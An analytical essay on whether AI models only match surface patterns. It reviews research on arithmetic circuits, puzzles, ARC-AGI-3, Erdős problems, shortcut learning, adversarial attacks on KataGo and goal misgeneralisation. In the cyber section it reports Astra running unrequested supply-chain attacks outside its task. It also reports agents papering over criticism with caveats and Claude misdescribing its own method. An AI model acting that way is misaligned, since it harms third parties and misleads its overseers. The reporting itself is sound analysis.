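Because errors compound over a long task, small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. With accuracy p per step and no corrections, a model has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 ÷ ln p steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%, ten times as many. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy per step was not constant. Models that did not write out their reasoning made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes, as if they were continuing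 a pattern of errors. Reasoning models largely did not show this effect.

A constant error rate per move does not fit all of Apple's results. Suppose half of the eight-disc attempts go wrong by move 45. At that rate, about 38% of five-disc attempts should also go wrong within the puzzle's 31 moves, yet Claude solved that puzzle nearly every time. A constant rate also would not explain why Claude failed sooner with twelve discs than with ten. More discs may make each move harder to get right, but the number of discs should not matter so much to a model that has fully learned the method. The most likely explanation is that the models had learned part of the method, had some familiarity with small towers, and tended to make occasional errors.

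Newer models still collapse when puzzles get hard enough, though the point of collapse has moved. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2025 on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but all except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed on the fourth. The ranking changed with the puzzle. GPT-5 Pro, which collapsed on that Hanoi level, was the best at finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. It still solved these at level six, while most of the others had failed from level three onward. Only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, and no model solved the fifth.

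A solver that reasons correctly can still fail suddenly as puzzles get harder. The imaginary solver in the last column of the table of Hanoi moves uses exactly the right method, but its success rate falls from 86% at five discs to under 1% at ten because the number of moves grows so fast. Utsho and colleagues are therefore wrong to assume that real reasoning would get worse gradually and that a sudden collapse is a sign of surface rules. They also count an answer as a collapse if the model does not finish it within its token allowance, so some of the collapses may again reflect the length limit. Their results are better evidence that skill on one puzzle does not carry over to another than that models follow surface rules.

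If slips are the problem, checking should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi, which needs 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call to a language model, with only the information needed for that move. The system generated each move several times, discarded badly formatted replies, and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. It completed the task without an error, and small models that did not reason at length were good enough.

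In the worst case that Meyerson and colleagues analyse, the right move has only one wrong alternative. The vote then picks the right move with probability 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), where p is the chance that a single reply is right and k is the lead in votes that a move needs to win. If each reply is right 99% of the time, a lead of two votes leaves about one error in 10,000 moves, so a task of a million moves would almost certainly fail. A lead of four leaves about one error in 100 million, and the whole task then succeeds about 99% of the time.

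This weakens the sceptics' claim that small errors must ruin any long plan, but only for plans that people have already divided into tiny steps and that software around the model keeps in order. Voting also removes only errors that vary between replies. If the model has learned a false cue, all the replies may agree on the same wrong answer, just as male beetles at Dongara made the same mistake about the bottle.

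### How a network can learn to add

Behaviour alone doesn't settle which method a network uses, so some researchers have examined networks' inner workings. One of the clearest general procedures found so far is in a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got these right and nearly all the others wrong, as a system that relied on recall would. After much more training on the same sums, it got almost all the others right too.

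Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to turn numbers into angles. A twelve-hour clock, on which 9 + 5 gives 2, can illustrate the steps.

1. Each number becomes an angle. At 30° per hour, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°.
2. The network combines the sines and cosines of the two angles, using the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for the sine. This gives it the angle of the sum, 420°, which is the same position as 60°.
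3. It compares that angle with the angle of every possible answer, and scores each answer by the cosine of the difference. The answer 2 is at 60°, so it scores cos 0° = 1. The answer 3 is at 90° and scores cos 30° = 0.87, which is uncomfortably close.
4. It does the same thing with a different number of degrees per hour and adds the scores. At 150° per hour, the sum is at 300° and so is the answer 2, which scores 1 again. The answer 3 is now at 90° and scores −0.87.

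| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The right answer gets the maximum score at every speed, while a wrong answer that scores well at one speed tends to score badly at another. The real network used about five speeds for its 113 hours.

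Training on examples produced this procedure, which is neither recall nor a surface rule. Unlike carrying, it cannot handle a number absent from its training, because the network has no angle for that number. The example proves that training can find a general method, but not that it will do so in a large language model, which has thousands of other things to learn and may train on each only briefly.

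In one of the first close studies of arithmetic in language models, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) examined how models including Llama 3 8B answered short sums without written working. They found many neurons, the small units that make up a network, that each followed a narrow rule. One neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when it ends in a certain digit. Each neuron makes a group of answers more likely, and the model picks the answer with the most support.

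As an invented example, suppose a model is adding 34 and 58. One neuron promotes answers from 85 to 95, another promotes answers ending in 2, and a third promotes even numbers. Only 92 fits all three rules. No single rule is enough to add two numbers, but a large enough collection of them gives the right answer most of the time. A sceptic can fairly call these surface rules, but using them is very different from looking up stored sums, and it works for many sums that were not in the training data.

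*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal signals estimates the size of the answer, at around 92. Another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, the method that people explain in its training data. A model's own account of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

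This method is very similar to the earlier surface rule for addition, but its estimate is better. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 always leads to the right one. The crude rule failed on 46 + 37 because its estimate was off by 7. A surface rule and a reliable procedure can have the same design, so a tester would have to check how accurate the estimate remains on longer numbers.

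### Planning a rhyme and counting a line

The same Anthropic study found a model preparing for words well before it wrote them. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending with "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". Signals for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed those signals, the model wrote a different line ending with "habit". When they inserted signals for "green", it wrote a line leading up to "green", even though that word didn't rhyme.

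These interventions are stronger evidence than the signals alone because they show that the signals affected what the model wrote. They are also evidence against the common inference that a system that outputs one token at a time cannot plan beyond the next one. But the plan covered only a single line of verse, so it does not show that the model has long-term aims or could keep to a plan for a week.

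Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines, found a similar mix of skill and weakness. To break a line in the right place, a model has to work out how long the lines are, how many characters it has used so far and whether the next word will fit. It has to do this even though it receives text as tokens of different lengths, not as individual characters. The study found that the model keeps a running count of characters and compares it with the width of the earlier lines. This procedure is general, since it works on text the model has never processed before.

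The same mechanism that counts well can also respond to a misleading cue and go wrong. The researchers could disrupt the count by inserting two @ signs into the text, probably because the pair has a special meaning in records of code changes.

All this work has limits. Anthropic was studying its own model, and Lindsey and colleagues said their tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They traced a simplified copy of the model, which leaves some of the model's workings unexplained. Successful traces show that certain procedures exist, but not what share of a model's skill depends on such procedures.

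### A board without rules and orbits without gravity

For some sceptics, understanding means connecting symbols to things in the world. They can accept the results on arithmetic and rhyme and still question whether a model that learns from sequences of symbols can represent what the symbols are about. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this with Othello, a game in which players put discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over the opponent's discs that they trap. The researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from random legal games. Each move was given only as the name of a square, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training, only about one in 10,000 of the network's top predictions was an illegal move.

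They then trained a probe, a small separate program used to look for a fact in a network's internal numbers. The probe could identify, with few errors, which squares were empty and the colour of the disc on each of the others. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal numbers to represent one disc as the other colour. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network therefore had a world model of the board.

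Like Bender and Koller's octopus, Othello-GPT learned only from sequences, yet it recovered some of the structure behind them. But a list of moves fully determines the state of an Othello board, while a text about coconuts leaves out almost everything about them. In 2024, researchers who looked at individual neurons concluded that Othello-GPT computes the board state using many local rules. So a world model can consist of many small shortcuts.

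The best counter-case is the orbit study that Krishnan used to explain his distinction between patterns and generators. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. Newton's formula for the force that keeps a planet in orbit is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formula holds for every pair of bodies, so a network that had found it should be able to apply it to new problems.

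To test this, Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further to predict the force itself. They then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The formulas made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems gave different ones. The network had learned to continue the curves without learning what produces them. This is possible because an undisturbed planet keeps following the same ellipse, so a good description of the ellipse is enough to predict where the planet will be next.

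The researchers applied the same kind of test to networks trained on Othello. When these networks got a board wrong, the mistaken board often allowed the same next moves as the real one. Differences between such boards do not matter for predicting legal moves, just as the difference between a female and a bottle did not matter to beetles before bottles existed. The earlier result still holds, because the original interventions did change the network's moves, but this one suggests that what a network represents is tied closely to what its training rewarded.

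The orbit experiment is strong evidence that a model can predict accurately without having found the underlying law. As Krishnan noted, it is much weaker evidence that models cannot find laws. The network was small and learned only from orbits, whereas Newton also knew about falling objects and the tides.

### Several methods in one model

Claude's addition of 36 and 59 shows why it makes little sense to ask whether a whole model "only" matches surface patterns. Claude gets the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9 by something close to recalling a fact. It uses rough rules about size to estimate the total at 92. It then combines the two results with a procedure that works on sums it has never seen. If a single addition can involve all three senses of pattern matching, a product that writes programs, translates poems and answers medical questions will involve a mixture too.

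The sceptics' claim that models learn only surface patterns is therefore true for some tasks and not others. The evidence supports it well for the 2024 models that subtracted small kiwis, and for the orbit network when the task is to find a force. The claim is false for the network that does clock arithmetic, and it fits Claude's line counting badly. For the Tower of Hanoi the evidence is mixed, and the answer changes if the model can write a program or get its moves checked.

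Naming the task also matters because a shortcut can be good enough for one use and useless for another. The orbit network can predict where a planet will be next month without having learned the law of gravity, but it can't be relied on to steer a spacecraft. Firing the engine takes the spacecraft off its ellipse, and predicting where it will go then requires the law.

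## How far pattern-based systems get on new and difficult tasks

A sceptic can accept that models mix several methods and still consider them harmless, provided that pattern fitting has a limit and serious harm requires ability beyond it. If pattern matching means recall and surface rules, that limit should show on tasks unlike anything in the training data. On some such tasks, scores have risen from almost zero to almost perfect in little more than a year. Models still fail at others, and those failures are a better guide to where a limit might be.

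### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that come with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player has to discover everything else, including what counts as winning. In the game tu93, for example, the player must learn to get through a maze, then to deal with guards, and then to allow for moving patrols. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so general knowledge is little help.

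*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the games, guards against recall. The Foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private. It treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate programs. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that every game is solvable by some people, though a typical person may well fail at several.

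The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and a model takes a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap for very fast play. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

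ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the new model from the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because the model was run with two different harnesses, the software that shows it each screen and passes on its moves. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

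| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with its memory intact than at the highest setting without it, so much of the gap comes from forgetting. OpenAI had made the same complaint in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI prefers the higher numbers, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation.

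Models should be compared on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between that 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large rise.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from AI, because a system that tries things blindly wastes moves. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent may win such games by continuing to search, without revising its ideas in response to evidence. Astra's low action count makes blind search in the game itself unlikely. Astra could still have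 searched in its reasoning, which does not count as an action, but it would then need some representation of how the game works. Its notes look like such a representation. They record where objects are, how they interact and which moves to make next, in a shorthand that Astra made up as it played.

A sceptic's better objection is that developers may have trained Astra on many similar games. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, which used puzzles on coloured grids. A company can have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' own colour code (3 is green, 6 is magenta), although the prompt didn't mention it.

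If OpenAI did this for ARC-AGI-3, whether on purpose or not, Astra's score would be evidence of great skill at one family of games, but weaker evidence of skill at unfamiliar tasks in general. ARC Prize itself is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. But recalling stored examples cannot explain success on private games, and a rule that works on games this varied is unlikely to be a surface rule.

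### Mathematics with and without known answers

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A sample problem from the original collection asks for a polynomial p of degree 19 such that the curve p(x) = p(y) splits into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. A few further conditions fix the polynomial, and the solver must then work out p(19), a 25-digit number that nobody could guess. Although the question is new, a mathematician who recognises that Chebyshev polynomials, a family known since the nineteenth century, produce such a curve can finish with a calculation.

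The hardest FrontierMath problems are in Tier 4, which Epoch added in July 2025. In the launch post for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 98% on that tier. Estimated limits on this kind of task have not lasted long. When GPT-5 was the leading model, Epoch pooled many models' attempts at 290 FrontierMath problems and found that 57% had been solved at least once. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it estimated that those models would probably not get past 70% even with unlimited attempts. That may have been true of those models, but it did not show how far later ones would get.

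The Tier 4 problems all have known answers, but *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the hundreds of questions the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular, and he picked ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step.

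Problem 126 is about how few primes can divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set of whole numbers as the set gets larger. For the set {1, 3, 5}, the sums are 4, 6 and 8, and the only primes that divide at least one of them are 2 and 3. In 1934, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that for a set of n numbers, the count of such primes grows at least as fast as log n. Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster than that, and Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, this raises the proven minimum from about 14 primes to 1,000.

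Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which cost more than $220,000 in total, and it solved three more. One of these was a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI concludes that such breakthroughs are "real but still fairly uncommon".

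They have since become more common. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. This count is not a score for any model, because it does not come from attempts under Epoch's fixed budget.

A fixed list and budget matter because companies announce their successes and rarely count their failures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI has admitted failing on other major problems but has not disclosed how many. Announcements can also be wrong about what is new. In October 2025, a vice president of OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. That is useful work, but much closer to recall than to solving an open problem.

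Astra could not have recalled a proof of problem 126, because none existed. It proved the result in all four attempts, apparently using three different arguments. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a solution to an open problem may combine familiar techniques in a new way, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. A sceptic could therefore still call Astra's work pattern matching in the widest sense. But pattern matching in that sense has now settled questions that defeated mathematicians for decades, so a system limited to it can still solve very hard problems.

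### Research that no program can check

Most research has no pass-or-fail test like Lean's check of a proof, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that models do much worse without one. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

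They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own first approaches, but dropped them after small and weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were not good enough, the agents added caveats instead of reconsidering the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

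The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but this did not happen.

This is some of the best evidence on the sceptics' side. The agents gave up on promising plans and failed to act on clear signs that something was wrong, and a system with those habits would struggle to carry out a long scheme against human opposition. But the evidence is thin. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways in a repeat of one experiment, but nobody has published a similar test of Astra. A system could also do great harm with good engineering and no original ideas.

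*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatically marked tests can overstate or understate what models can do. Such tests favour tasks that can be specified precisely, which makes models look more capable than they are, while a clumsy set-up can hide a model's abilities. The marking can also be faulty. When Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report that two problems were removed from another of its collections in July because the checking programs might have missed correct solutions.

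Another popular measure, the time horizon, has reached the top of its reliable range. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses it to estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate is good evidence that the model can do long and fairly complex work, but not that it can do so reliably or that models will soon manage projects lasting months.

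### Computer attacks and laboratory work

Results in computer security count against the view that pattern-based systems do well only at tasks that are harmless by themselves, such as games and theorems. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, lists the security results that OpenAI reported for Astra. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On ExploitGym, they scored 42.4% and 30.3%, so even Astra, the newer model, failed more than half the time.

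The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in a simulated network after OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means breaking into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The targets were outside the assigned task, and nobody had asked for the attack. A simulation may be easier to attack than a real network with people watching it, so the rates do not carry over directly. But they show that a model can put many steps of an attack together, which would be very difficult for a system limited to recall.

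The evidence from biology is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

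Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

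So few people finished the trial that it could have missed a moderate effect, though probably not a huge one. It also tested only beginners, using models from mid-2025, before most of the gains described here. Still, models already did very well on written biology tests by then, and little of that ability carried over to the beginners' laboratory work.

Across these results, models' success depends more on feedback than on whether a task is new. The ARC Prize Foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that current reasoning models can automate work in any field where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to tell whether an answer is correct. Lean provides that check for mathematics, and an attacker trying to break into a computer can tell whether the attempt worked. By contrast, experiments with living cells take days to fail and seldom show why, and no program can determine whether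 a research idea is worth pursuing. If the Foundation is right, models' abilities do have a limit, but that limit is high in some fields where they could do serious damage.

### Are these systems still pattern matchers?

Some sceptics reply that the high-scoring systems are no longer plain language models, because developers have added search, tools and the kind of rule-based software that Hector Zenil partly credits for recent mathematical results. Such combinations are often called neurosymbolic systems. One example is Tycho, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. A model plays the game while another component writes a program that represents the game's rules, tests it for errors and uses it for planning. Tycho's developers reported a score of 100% on the public games, but ARC Prize does not treat that score as evidence of general ability.

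Some of the evidence favours the reply. The Foundation says that base models, which answer without working through a problem first, can only memorise and blend patterns from their training data, and that they still do poorly on its 2019 puzzles. A model's score can also reflect the insight of the people who built its tools. A harness that researchers at Duke University had designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

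But tools cannot explain the whole improvement. All five models in the Erdős experiment had the same proof checker, mathematical software and library of papers, and only Astra solved anything. Astra also scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, which supplies no tools, although a company could have its model use some out of sight. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, the model wrote its own symbolic software for the maze game, with one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. It then checked the programs' predictions against what happened on the screen.

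Even if the reply is right, and a network with no tools, no memory and no chance to work through a problem could never do anything dangerous, the sceptic's argument would cover only a kind of system that companies have largely stopped selling. Developers routinely give their models memory, code and web access, and anyone can download a proof checker. If an attacker locks a hospital's records, the harm is the same even if the language model only suggested the commands and an ordinary program ran them.

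## What learned shortcuts do outside training conditions

A system whose shortcut fails outside training conditions may lose its competence, like a hospital delivery robot that stops in a corridor because someone has repainted the floor. Or it may keep its competence and apply it to the wrong thing, like a robot that steers skilfully round beds and trolleys to a ward whose patients have moved. Staff will soon notice the stopped robot, but the second one looks as if it is working and goes on delivering. The male jewel beetle resembles the second robot. Some machine failures are like the beetle's, and others are closer to a loss of skill.

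### Stars, moons and scented paint

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in more demanding conditions, such as everyday use. Standard tests miss them because developers usually collect one set of examples, train the system on most of it and test it on a random part they held back, so any accidental regularity in the training examples also appears in the test.

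"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives as its simplest example a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in training was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to go by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. Networks trained on photographs make similar mistakes. Most photographed cows stand on grass, and a network may fail to recognise one on a beach.

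Geirhos and colleagues think such networks do generalise, but in a direction nobody intended. For example, some image networks confidently label certain abstract patterns as guitars, though a person sees no guitar in them. The networks have applied a learned rule to pictures unlike any they trained on. Whether a system has lost its skill or is misapplying it hardly matters if it only labels pictures, because the label is wrong either way. The difference starts to matter when a system takes many actions in a row.

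Animals learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. The story comes from a colleague's recollection of the early 1990s, not a published experiment, so it is only an illustration. It supports the sceptics' warning that a good score on a test may not measure the ability the test is named for. But it gives no reason to think the rats were harmless, since rats can eat stored food whether they find it by sight or by smell.

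### Cues that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are inputs altered to cause a network to make a mistake, such as a picture of a gorilla changed so that a classifier labels it a school bus. In one experiment, a face-recognition network identified a woman as a male colleague 88% of the time when she wore glasses with a special pattern on the frames. Such mistakes seem to show that these networks learned meaningless cues that happened to work on ordinary pictures.

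Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested that conclusion in three steps:

1. They trained a network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They altered photographs slightly so that this network mislabelled them. A picture of a dog might now come out as "cat", though people would still see a dog.
3. They trained a new network on the altered pictures alone, with the wrong labels attached.

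The new network was trained only on pictures whose labels a person would call wrong. Yet when Ilyas and colleagues gave it ordinary photographs, it labelled them correctly far more often than chance would explain. The alterations must therefore have contained something that also occurs in photographs of real cats. Such cues, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, predict labels well in ordinary pictures, but tiny changes can disrupt them and people cannot make sense of them.

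A critic objected that knowledge had leaked from the original network, which had trained on correct labels and had produced the wrong ones. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that only knowledge of the non-robust features could have leaked this way.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) accepts that some of these cues may be real patterns that only an "alien" kind of perception can detect. He thinks the dispute leaves out the possibility that others are artefacts, which are regular effects of the way an instrument processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is evidence of a bright light nearby, but a viewer who mistook it for an object in the scene would be wrong. The change in a train horn's pitch as the train passes can mislead a listener in a similar way, but weather forecasters use the same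 effect to measure speed. Buckner concludes that researchers should find out where a network's strange cues come from before discarding or trusting them.

A mistake that no person would make is poor evidence that a network has learned nothing. The network may be using a cue that does accompany cats, but that someone has added to a picture of a dog, much as a brewery put a female beetle's colour and dimples on a bottle. The network is still hard to rely on, because people cannot check a cue they cannot see. When Ilyas and colleagues removed such cues, called non-robust features, from the training pictures, the networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

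### How to lose at Go with 99% confidence

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, is harder to dismiss as crude than an image network. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 97% of its games.

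The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo by drawing it into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture.

The evidence that the weakness exists is stronger than the evidence that any weak amateur can exploit it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says that an amateur could copy the strategy, but the person whose results Wang and colleagues report was a Go expert on their team. He studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other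 people have since beaten several other leading programs with ring attacks.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo, put one version through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a new Go program on a different kind of network. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each program. The middle column is roughly the number of positions the defending program examined before each move. A few thousand positions are enough for KataGo to play better than the best humans.

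| Defending program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practised on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practised on rings | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 65,536 | 27% |
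| KataGo, May 2024, more practice again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates do not form a trend, because some attackers trained for much longer than others, and a few rates rest on only 40 or 50 games. But every defence failed against a new attacker. Longer search helped but did not solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not involve rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched only 512 positions per move, but worked less well against deeper searches.

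KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings, whereas a person who understands the danger of a ring can recognise it in any size or place. In *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of the results, KataGo's developer points out that there are so many different ring positions that practice on examples can cover only some of them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself and never faces an opponent that plays differently.

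KataGo was still trying to win, and it still played brilliantly everywhere except around the ring, so it failed because it lacked competence in one kind of position, not because its aim had changed. Such a gap is dangerous mainly when people rely on a system or an enemy looks for it. People might be able to beat a rogue superhuman AI with a similar trick, but Wang and colleagues could practise against a copy of KataGo that did not change, and they could lose without consequence.

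### The coin and the misleading guide

In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skill but uses it for the wrong aim. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end. In every training level, getting the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward.

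*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that shows both kinds of failure. The agent moves around a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each game. It gains points for a correct sphere and loses points for a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order visited the spheres in turn, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

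The researchers then turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map and scored about zero. In a second test, they left its view alone but gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that partner expertly and lost more and more points, ending with a much lower score than in the first test. It could observe its own recent rewards, so it had the evidence it needed to stop, but it kept following, as the male beetle stays on his bottle.

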